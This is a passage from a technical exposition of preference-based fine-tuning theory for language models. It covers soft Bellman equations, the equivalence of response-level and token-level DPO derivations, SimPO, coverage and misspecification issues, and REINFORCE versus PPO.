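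The higher value is correct because the random outcomes in this average are the model's own later tokens. The reference model writes a second A half the time, and the trained model can learn to write it 90% of the time. Its average reward is then 1.98, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.37 leaves the higher value, 1.61. In the gamble, the trajectory formula used the same arithmetic to raise the chance of winning from 10% to 94%, but no policy could achieve that increase.

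The gap between the two averages can be large. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, that $\beta = 0.1$, and that the reference model reaches a correct answer from some prefix 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.01, but the value of the prefix is $0.1 \log(0.99 + 0.01 \cdot e^{10}) = 0.54$. The optimal policy succeeds 99.6% of the time from that prefix.

The formula is useful in practice because its right side involves only the reference model. The values a network has to learn therefore stay fixed, whereas in PPO they change with the policy. The network can learn these fixed values from completed responses and their rewards by ordinary supervised learning. Zhou and colleagues train a 1-billion-parameter value model this way and use it to steer a 70-billion-parameter language model without changing the larger model's weights. Because they learn the whole distribution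 of rewards, they can change $\beta$ without retraining. Earlier methods steered with the reference model's average reward, which generally does not lead to the optimal policy.

### From the chain rule to the Bellman equation

The chain rule of probability also connects the whole-response and token-level solutions, without reinforcement learning or a value function. It turns any distribution over complete responses into next-token probabilities. In the four-response example, it gives the optimal token probabilities: a response starts with A with probability 0.500 + 0.056 = 0.556, and a second A follows the first with probability 0.500/0.556 = 0.9.

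*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this observation. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score $R(x,y)$ and a probability proportional to $e^{R(x,y)}$. An autoregressive language model instead gives each possible next token a score $q(s,a)$, called a logit, and a probability proportional to $e^{q(s,a)}$. The question is which logits reproduce a given energy-based model.

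Write $R$ as a sum of token rewards, with the whole reward on the last token if there is no natural division. The probability of a response is then proportional to $e^{r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_T,a_T)}$. To find the probability of everything before the last token, sum over the possible last tokens. The sum affects only the final factor, and it leaves

$$e^{r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}) + V(s_T)}, \qquad V(s_T) = \log \sum_a e^{r(s_T,a)}.$$

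The possible futures after the prefix $s_T$ now appear as one extra term, next to the reward of the token that led there. Repeating the step for each earlier token gives the logits

$$q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ ends the response},\\ r(s,a) + V_q(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad V_q(s) = \log \sum_a e^{q(s,a)},$$

where $s'$ is the prefix $s$ with $a$ appended. This is the soft Bellman equation for deterministic transitions with $\beta = 1$. A reference model enters by adding $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the score of each response.

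Blondel and colleagues prove that this mapping from token rewards to logits is a bijection. Subtracting $V_q(s')$ from $q(s,a)$ recovers the token reward. Any language model with a maximum response length is therefore the soft-optimal policy for some token rewards.

In general environments, we must prove that the soft Bellman equation even has a solution. The usual proof requires a discount factor below 1, and algorithms approach the solution by repeated updates. In text generation, the prefix grows with every token, so no response visits the same state twice, and a single pass from the end to the beginning solves the equation.

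That pass, which converts rewards into logits, is impossible to carry out for real models because it has to consider every possible response, and the number of responses grows exponentially with length. Converting logits into rewards takes work proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the response. Training a language model on preferences approximates the result of the pass without carrying it out.

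### Each prompt on its own

Gleave and Toyer's lemma requires a fixed starting state, which for text is the prompt. If prompts are random, with probabilities $\rho(x)$, one could apply the trajectory formula to prompts and responses together:

$$p(x,y) \propto \rho(x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(x) \propto \rho(x)\, Z(x).$$

This joint model gives extra weight to prompts with a high $Z(x)$, as if the language model could choose to receive questions that it answers well. This is the same optimism as before, now applied to the prompt, the only part of the text that the environment still draws at random.

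Suppose the prompt in the four-response example is one of two equally common prompts, and every response to the other prompt has a reward of 0, so that prompt's $Z$ is 1. The joint model gives the first prompt a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%, instead of 50%. The response probabilities within each prompt are still correct. Preference training avoids the problem because it draws prompts from a fixed distribution and the policy controls only the responses.

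$Z(x)$ still matters to anyone who reads rewards off a trained model. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) calls the formula for the sum of the log ratios "standard", but adds that $\log Z$ is a constant only when the prompt and any other context are fixed. In the example, the response BA has a reward of 1.386 and a log ratio of $\log 4 - \log 4.5 = -0.118$, while every response to the second prompt has a reward of 0 and a log ratio of 0. Ranking responses to both prompts by log ratio would therefore put the second prompt's responses above BA, even though their rewards are lower.

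### When the model only approximates the optimum

The proof also assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any token at any prefix. Zhang calls a target policy realizable if some setting of the model's parameters produces it. A real network shares its parameters across all prefixes, so it may be unable to produce the optimal policy exactly.

Blondel and colleagues show that if no logit differs from its optimal value by more than $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence is at most $2\varepsilon$ at any one prefix and at most $2T\varepsilon$ over a response of up to $T$ tokens. They combine this with an existing theorem to show that, for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, some Transformer that reads only the preceding text achieves that accuracy, although the size of its internal vectors has to grow with the vocabulary. The result does not guarantee that training will produce such a Transformer.

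The bound is weak for long responses. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 500 tokens, it allows a KL divergence of 10. For small errors, Hoeffding's lemma gives a much tighter bound. It limits the divergence at each prefix to $\varepsilon^2/2$, which adds up to 0.025 for the whole response.

Even so, errors can build up with length. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a language with tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, a reference model that picks each with equal probability, and a target that excludes every text containing *c*. The optimal policy picks *a* and *b* with equal probability. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, the policy picks *a* 52.4% of the time. A text of 10,000 tokens then contains about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. In this example, the distance between the policy's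 distribution over texts and the optimal policy's grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it is close to its maximum.

The errors build up because the estimate for a prefix differs from the average of the estimates one token later, so the estimated values no longer cancel and every step leaves a remainder. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward, the total error does not grow with length. Estimates learned from data rarely have this property, so the researchers propose an algorithm that sometimes erases tokens it has already written, which prevents the build-up for a broad class of errors.

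Blondel and colleagues tested their equivalence on languages small enough to list every text: 8 tokens with texts of length 4 (4,096 texts), and 4 tokens with texts of length 8 (65,536 texts). They trained an energy-based model that reads the whole text at once and an ordinary language model that reads only the preceding tokens, both on the same known distribution. The two models reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The language model's logits also converged to those given by applying the bijection to the energy-based model.

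When almost all the probability was on a single text, the KL divergence still fell to zero but the logits did not converge. Very different logits can give nearly the same probabilities when one option is almost certain. All these experiments fitted a given distribution, so they support the bijection but do not test preference training. They also do not show how hard the task is at realistic sizes, where the language model has to predict the value of all possible continuations from the prefix alone.

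Blondel and colleagues argue that the best solution to next-token training already takes the future into account through $V_q$, so a model that fails to plan must not have reached that solution. They are replying to researchers who consider next-token training inherently short-sighted. Zhou and colleagues studied such a failure with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead. Models trained on next tokens learn to pick a first step at random and then follow the path, so with five paths they succeed one time in five. Further training with REINFORCE or RPO, two methods that adjust the model's own weights, never raised accuracy above this level. Steering the same kind of model with learned values of $Q^*$ raised accuracy to nearly 100%, and steering with the reference model's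 average reward worked about as well.

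## When do comparisons of whole responses and token-level rewards lead to the same policy?

So far the reward was known, and the task was to find the best policy for it. But developers have only people's comparisons of responses. They can estimate a reward from these comparisons and then optimise the policy for it, or fit the policy to the comparisons directly, as DPO does. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, while a later derivation starts from token-level rewards. Both give the same loss, but only under conditions that real training often does not meet.

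### DPO with the response as one action

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat the response as one action because the transitions are deterministic. The best policy is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels:

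$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\Big).$$

DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. Researchers call its scaled log ratio, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the implicit reward of a response. DPO then minimises the same loss as a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the learned one:

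$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^l)\big)\big].$$

In the four-response example, AA has a reward of 2.197 and BA a reward of 1.386, so people prefer AA with probability $\sigma(0.811)$, or 69%. The optimal policy's log ratios for the two responses are 0.693 and −0.118, which also differ by 0.811. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted preferences match people's, as the optimal policy's do.

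### DPO from token rewards

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues start from the token-level Bradley–Terry model and run the soft Bellman equation backwards, from values to rewards. Because the next prefix is certain, each token's reward follows from the optimal policy and the values before and after the token:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

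Adding this up over the response cancels the intermediate values, as in the proof for a known reward, and leaves

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(x).$$

Both responses start from the prompt $x$, so $V^*(x)$ drops out of the comparison just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did. Every term in one derivation has an equal in the other:

| One action | Many actions | Why they are equal |
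|---|---|---|
| $r(x,y)$ | sum of the token rewards | the response's reward is their total |
| $\beta \log Z(x)$ | $V^*(x)$ | both make the probabilities add up to 1 |
| log ratio of the response | sum of the token log ratios | the logarithm of a product is a sum |

The two losses are therefore the same function of the model's parameters, both during training and at the optimum. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that the token-level interpretation "does not require algorithmic modifications".

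It provides no new training signal either. For one comparison, let $m$ be the difference between the two scaled log ratios in the loss. The gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})\Big].$$

The factor in front is the same for every token. If a summary loses because of one wrong number, training pushes down the probabilities of the wrong number and the harmless words around it with equal weight. A trained model can still have very different log ratios for different tokens, but it learns these differences from patterns across many comparisons.

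The second derivation does add a new interpretation of the trained model. Suppose a search algorithm ranks unfinished responses to a prompt $x$ by the sum of their reward so far, including the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and their value $V^*$. By the equation for token rewards, this sum equals $V^*(x)$ plus $\beta$ times the unfinished response's log-probability under the optimal policy. Since $V^*(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, ranking by that probability gives the same order without a value network.

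Rafailov and colleagues tried this on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Using five beams raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They interpret this as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward.

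### Why the KL penalty is the same in both views

The two derivations solve the same problem only if the KL penalty on complete responses equals the expected sum of the penalties at each token. Brown and colleagues rely on this equality, which is the chain rule for KL divergence and holds for every policy.

A response's log ratio is the sum of its token log ratios, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\Big].$$

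Now fix a position $t$ and a prefix $s_t$. The policy draws the next token from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, so the average log ratio at this prefix is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over the prefixes that $\pi$ produces and adding up the positions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

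Positions after the end of a response contribute nothing.

In the four-response example, the optimal policy's divergence at the first token is 0.0062. At the second token it is 0.3681 after an A and zero after a B. The policy generates A first with probability 0.556, so the second token contributes 0.2045 on average. The total, 0.2107, equals the divergence computed from the probabilities of the four complete responses.

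The prefixes must come from the trained policy. Weighting them by the reference model's probability of one half would give 0.1902 instead. Measuring the penalty therefore requires samples from the model being trained. DPO never draws any, and its loss uses only responses collected beforehand.

### What the equivalence requires

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Both responses answer the same prompt | the difference between the prompts' values stays in the comparison |
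| Both responses have ended, and the value after the end is zero | the values of the unfinished texts stay in the comparison |
| There is no discounting | the two views can rank a short and a long response differently |
| Preferences depend on the sum of token rewards | DPO finds the best policy for a different score |
| The policy can assign any probabilities | the result depends on which pairs people compared |
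| The comparisons cover the relevant responses | other responses can gain probability at no cost |

**Both responses in a comparison must answer the same prompt.** In the earlier example with two prompts, BA had a lower log ratio than the second prompt's responses, although its reward is higher. People who compared BA with one of those responses would prefer BA 80% of the time, but the DPO formula predicts 47%. Training on such pairs would move the model away from the optimal policy to correct an error caused only by the missing $Z$.

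**Finished responses.** If a response stops at an unfinished prefix $s$, the sum of its log ratios also contains the value $V^*(s)$ of what could still follow. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO on truncated responses still leads to the optimal policy if people's preferences between those responses depend on the reward so far plus this value. No such labels exist, and the paper's method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keeps the label from the full responses.

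They justify this by arguing that the difference between the two values becomes negligible for long prefixes. That can't hold in general, because if the reward comes only at the end, the reward so far is zero and the values contain the whole difference between the two texts. They have better evidence from generating new endings for the truncated responses. The original ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data, so the old label is usually right for the new pair.

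Breaking the condition slightly can improve results in practice, though the theorem no longer applies. POET raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 12.9% to 24.7% for one model based on Mistral 7B. For a Llama 3 model, however, it lowered the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 36.3% to 29.1%.

Suppose the model's first token decides between a one-token response and a ten-token response, each with probability one half under the reference model. The remaining nine tokens of the long response are then certain. The short response earns a reward of 1 and the long one 1.2, both at the end, with no discounting and $\beta = 1$. People who judge complete responses slightly prefer the long one, and DPO gives it a probability of $e^{1.2}/(e^{1.2}+e^{1}) = 0.55$.

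A token-level algorithm with a discount factor of 0.95 multiplies the long response's reward by $0.95^9 = 0.63$, which lowers it to 0.76. The best policy for this discounted objective gives the long response a probability of 0.44. The two methods therefore rank the responses differently, although they start from the same rewards.

A discounted version of DPO is possible. If people's preferences followed discounted rewards, weighting each token's log ratio by $\gamma^t$, with $t=0$ at the first token, would make the values cancel again. But the weighted sum is no longer the log ratio of the whole response, so the one-action derivation can't produce this loss. Rafailov and colleagues build on earlier work on inverting the Bellman equation, which needed a discount factor below 1, and show that token generation doesn't need one.

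One condition is that people's preferences follow the sum of the token rewards. A whole-response score can always meet this condition by placing the full score on the last token, but the condition matters when the token rewards have a meaning of their own. Suppose one response has two steps worth 1 each, and another has four steps worth 0.8 each. The totals are 2 and 3.2, so a preference model based on totals predicts that people choose the shorter response 23% of the time. People who judge the average quality of a step would choose it 55% of the time. DPO trained on their comparisons learns the best policy for average quality, even if the developer wanted the highest total.

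Some researchers assume that people judge responses by regret, meaning how far each step falls short of the best one available. For finished answers to the same prompt, this predicts the same preferences as assuming that people judge total reward. A token's scaled log ratio equals its advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, and the advantages add up to the total reward minus $V^*(x)$. That last term cancels when two answers are compared because it depends only on the prompt.

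### SimPO and the average over length

A popular variant of DPO divides by length on purpose. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and score a response by its average log-probability per token. They also require the preferred response to win by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y^w|}\log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^l|}\log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x) - m\Big)\Big].$$

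The argument is that text generation roughly favours responses with a high average log-probability, so training should use the same measure. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

Without the length averaging and the margin, this loss can be derived much like DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the best policy proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ cancels as before. They describe both the length averaging and the margin as "post-hoc empirical modifications" that don't follow from the derivation.

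The averaging changes which policy is best. With a margin of zero and unlimited comparisons of all responses, the policy that fits people's preferences satisfies

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) = r(x,y) - c(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y \mid x) = e^{|y|\,(r(x,y)-c(x))/\beta},$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, equally good, one twice as long as the other. The entropy objective gives each a probability of one half. Under SimPO, if the short response has probability $p$, the long one has $p^2$, and $p + p^2 = 1$ gives 0.618 and 0.382. No choice of $\beta$ removes this preference for the short response.

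SimPO also in effect divides $\beta$ by the length of the response, which multiplies differences in reward by that length. Its $\beta$ therefore isn't comparable to DPO's. Suppose two responses of 100 tokens differ in reward by 0.1, with $\beta = 2$, a value that Meng and colleagues recommend. The unaveraged formula makes the better response 1.05 times as probable as the other, but SimPO makes it 148 times as probable.

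The margin distorts the rewards further. With $m = 1$, a true lead of 1 becomes a fitted lead of 1.65, and a true lead of 2 becomes 2.88. If three responses have true rewards spaced one unit apart, no policy can fit all three pairs, because the two smaller fitted leads add up to 3.30 rather than 2.88.

SimPO can still work well. Starting from Mistral 7B, it achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Meng and colleagues also found that the model wrote longer and worse text without the averaging. However, the policy with the highest benchmark win rate need not be the one that maximises the KL-penalised reward.

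The theoretical link to maximum entropy doesn't explain SimPO's success, though. Çağatan and Akgün trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with a length-averaged entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own responses during training. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty works well, all the models over-optimised the reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at lower rates and never beat its starting point. In the stable runs of the smallest model, removing the bonus worked about as well. They ran each setting only once, but the results support their suggestion that SimPO is stable because of the fixed dataset and the margin.

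### When the model cannot represent the best policy

DPO's derivation assumes that the network can represent $\pi^*$, but it generally can't. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that in that case DPO finds the policy whose log ratios come closest to predicting people's preferences, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data.

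Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1 and a policy with a single parameter, which gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$. Raising the first response's probability therefore always lowers that of the second, which is the best one. Gopalan and colleagues work with a large $\beta$, but the effect is easy to compute at $\beta = 1$ with unlimited comparisons:

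| Training | $\theta$ | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, only the first and third responses compared | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Correct reward, then policy optimisation | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 |

In the third row, people correctly prefer the first response to the third. The model can learn this only by raising $\theta$, which nearly eliminates the best response and leaves the model worse than before training. The proposition of Gopalan and colleagues still holds when the other pairs are present, as long as they are much rarer. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss so that the policy alone no longer has to account for every preference. It outperformed DPO in their tests on language models.

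The two-stage method in the last row has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a good reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares it with DPO, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum, both methods find the optimal policy. If only the policy is too limited, the two-stage method is at least as good as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO is at least as good. This last case is realistic too, since InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

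With limited data, the methods can differ even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to use few features has an error of order $(k \log d)/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. DPO does worse because the reward's simple structure is not apparent once the reward is expressed as log ratios.

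Writing DPO in terms of tokens fixes none of these problems, because it leaves the loss unchanged and therefore also the loss's minimiser within a limited set of policies.

### When the comparisons miss responses

Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each and never writes a third. People who compare the two have no preference. A model that gives them 45% each and the third response 10% predicts these comparisons perfectly, and so does a model that gives them 1% each and the third 98%. In each model, the log ratios of the first two responses fall by the same amount, and the loss depends only on the difference between them. The third response doesn't affect the loss because nobody compared it with anything.

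The actual objective penalizes a model for writing anything that the reference model never writes, because the KL divergence is then infinite. Song and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that DPO can end up with an objective of minus infinity, even if its implicit rewards for the two compared responses are nearly correct in absolute terms. To rule this out, they need global coverage, which means that there is a constant $C$ such that no policy makes any response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference model does. DPO then falls short of the optimal objective value by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implicit rewards on the reference model's responses.

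A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so a finite $C$ exists, but it is too large to be useful. Among the 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻¹¹³ or less. A policy that always writes that continuation makes it at least 10¹¹³ times as probable as the reference model does.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model requires less coverage from the reference model than DPO does. If the learned rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$, the penalty on the model's own samples keeps its KL divergence from the reference model below $2R/\beta$, so the reference model only has to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues therefore add such a penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, samples responses from the model during training but needs no labels for them. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model,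 HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% compared with DPO.

Early users of DPO were puzzled that the probability of preferred responses often falls during training. This can be correct. In the four-response example, people prefer BA to AB 80% of the time, but the optimal policy lowers the probability of BA from 0.25 to 0.222 because AA is better still. If the data cover only BA and AB, however, the comparisons don't determine whether the lost probability should go to AA or to BB, so where it goes depends on how the network generalises. Song and colleagues give an example in which a policy with few parameters correctly raises the probability of the best response even though the data never include it. Parameter sharing, which caused harm in the three-response example, can therefore also help.

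More data of the same kind does not reliably fix poor coverage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that even with unlimited comparisons for DPO, it is hard for a dataset fixed in advance to cover enough responses for the strongest models. Collecting new comparisons during training eases the coverage requirement. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a guarantee for XPO, a version of DPO that explores new responses, that depends on the best coverage any distribution could offer rather than on the reference model's coverage.

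Other recent methods leave the gaps in the data and make the model conservative where they occur. Their guarantees require the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, rather than all policies. Most of these methods assume that the developer knows which distribution produced the responses. This is often false for public datasets. For example, the widely used UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from a mix of models, including GPT-4.

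*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. Its method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, after a correction for each prompt. A response therefore stays improbable if only one model assigns it a high probability, perhaps by accident. In the paper's experiments, DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and stayed level.

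PEPO also gives different policies for whole responses and tokens. Suppose one model gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Both models give the whole response a probability of 0.45, so the minimum across models is 0.45. Taking the minimum at each token instead gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and rescaling the probabilities at each step does not generally restore the whole-response result. Barla and colleagues can sample exactly from the whole-response version by drawing complete responses and rejecting some. This gave the highest win rate but was slow, so they used the token version in their large experiments.

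Their proof covers only policies that can assign any probability to any response, with a finite number of prompts and responses. Guarantees for more general policy classes exist, but they require knowing the data distribution and still assume that the class contains the optimal policy. Barla and colleagues call it an open question whether a method like DPO can have such a guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

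## Does it matter in reinforcement learning whether the response or the token is the action?

DPO usually learns from comparisons that developers collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training, and an algorithm uses their rewards to move the model's parameters $\theta$ along the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward. This gradient is the same whether the response or the token counts as the action, so the choice matters only where an algorithm departs from the exact gradient, as most algorithms in use do.

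### One gradient, written two ways

The expected reward for a prompt is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$ over all responses. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

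The REINFORCE estimator, which dates from 1992, samples a response and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the estimate is the same whether the action is the whole response or each token.

A token-level algorithm weights each token by the rewards that come from that token onward. With one reward at the end and no discounting, this weight is $R(x,y)$ for every token, so the two estimates agree on every single sample. If each token also carries a KL penalty, the token-level estimate leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens, which a later token can't affect. The two estimates then differ on individual samples but still agree on average. Wang and colleagues derive this from an identity that holds for any number $b(s)$ fixed before the model draws the token:

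$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

For the same reason, an algorithm may subtract from the reward any baseline that depends only on the prefix. This changes the variance of the estimate but not its average.

Suppose the trained model in the four-response example still equals the reference model, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of starting with A. The gradient estimates from AA, AB, BA and BB are then 1.10, 0, −0.69 and −0.69, with an average of −0.07 and a variance of 0.54. Subtracting the average reward of 1.24 from every reward leaves the average estimate at −0.07 and cuts the variance to 0.15.

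The gradient is negative even though the optimal policy starts with A more often than the reference model does. This is because the gradient depends on how the current model completes its responses, and after a first A, that model still generates the worthless AB half the time. The sign changes once training has made a second A likely enough.

None of this requires deterministic transitions, because even in a random environment the transition probabilities don't depend on $\theta$ and so drop out of the gradient. Determinism matters only for treating a complete response as one action.

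### The return of REINFORCE

When PPO was the standard method, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* for treating the whole response as the action. PPO keeps up to four models in memory, including a network that estimates the value of each prefix. Ahmadian and colleagues considered this network unnecessary because the transitions are deterministic and the learned reward arrives only at the end. They tested plain REINFORCE, with a moving average of past rewards as its baseline, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO draws several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one.

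The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4, for models with about 7 billion parameters trained on Reddit summaries and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Action | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
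| PPO | token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | no sampling | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The second and third rows come closest to directly testing the two views. Vanilla policy gradient weights each token by the rewards from that token onward and learns a baseline for each prefix. It scores 0.3 to 3 points below REINFORCE, so treating tokens as actions was unnecessary here but did little harm. PPO did much worse, but its Llama model's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 or more for every other method. That run may reflect a poor configuration as much as a weakness of PPO.

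Practitioners have since adopted part of this proposal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes renewed interest in REINFORCE-style training now that verifiers and unit tests can score finished answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, also drops the value network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. But GRPO kept PPO's token-level ratios and clipping, which Ahmadian and colleagues had found unnecessary.

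### Values of unfinished responses

PPO estimates how much better a token is than the model's average choice at that prefix. It uses a learned value $V(s)$, the expected later reward under the current model, and combines one-step errors:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, and the estimate is the sum of the later rewards minus $V(s_t)$. The value then serves only as a baseline, so its errors do not bias the gradient. At a lower $\lambda$, part of $V(s_{t+1})$ remains and replaces rewards that the algorithm could have observed. This substitution, called bootstrapping, reduces the variance but passes the value network's errors on to the policy.

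Bootstrapping would work very well for text if the value estimates were exact, because the next prefix is certain and $\delta_t$ would equal the token's true advantage, with no noise from the environment. But errors in learned values can reverse an update. In the four-response example, the reference model's average reward is 1.10 after a first A and 1.39 after a first B. If the value network wrongly estimates 2.0 for A, training at $\lambda = 0$ raises the probability of A instead of lowering it, and sampling more responses doesn't help while the estimate stays wrong.

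Ahmadian and colleagues ran PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, leave value networks out of their analysis because they found no general and scalable way to make them reliable.

### One ratio per token or one per response

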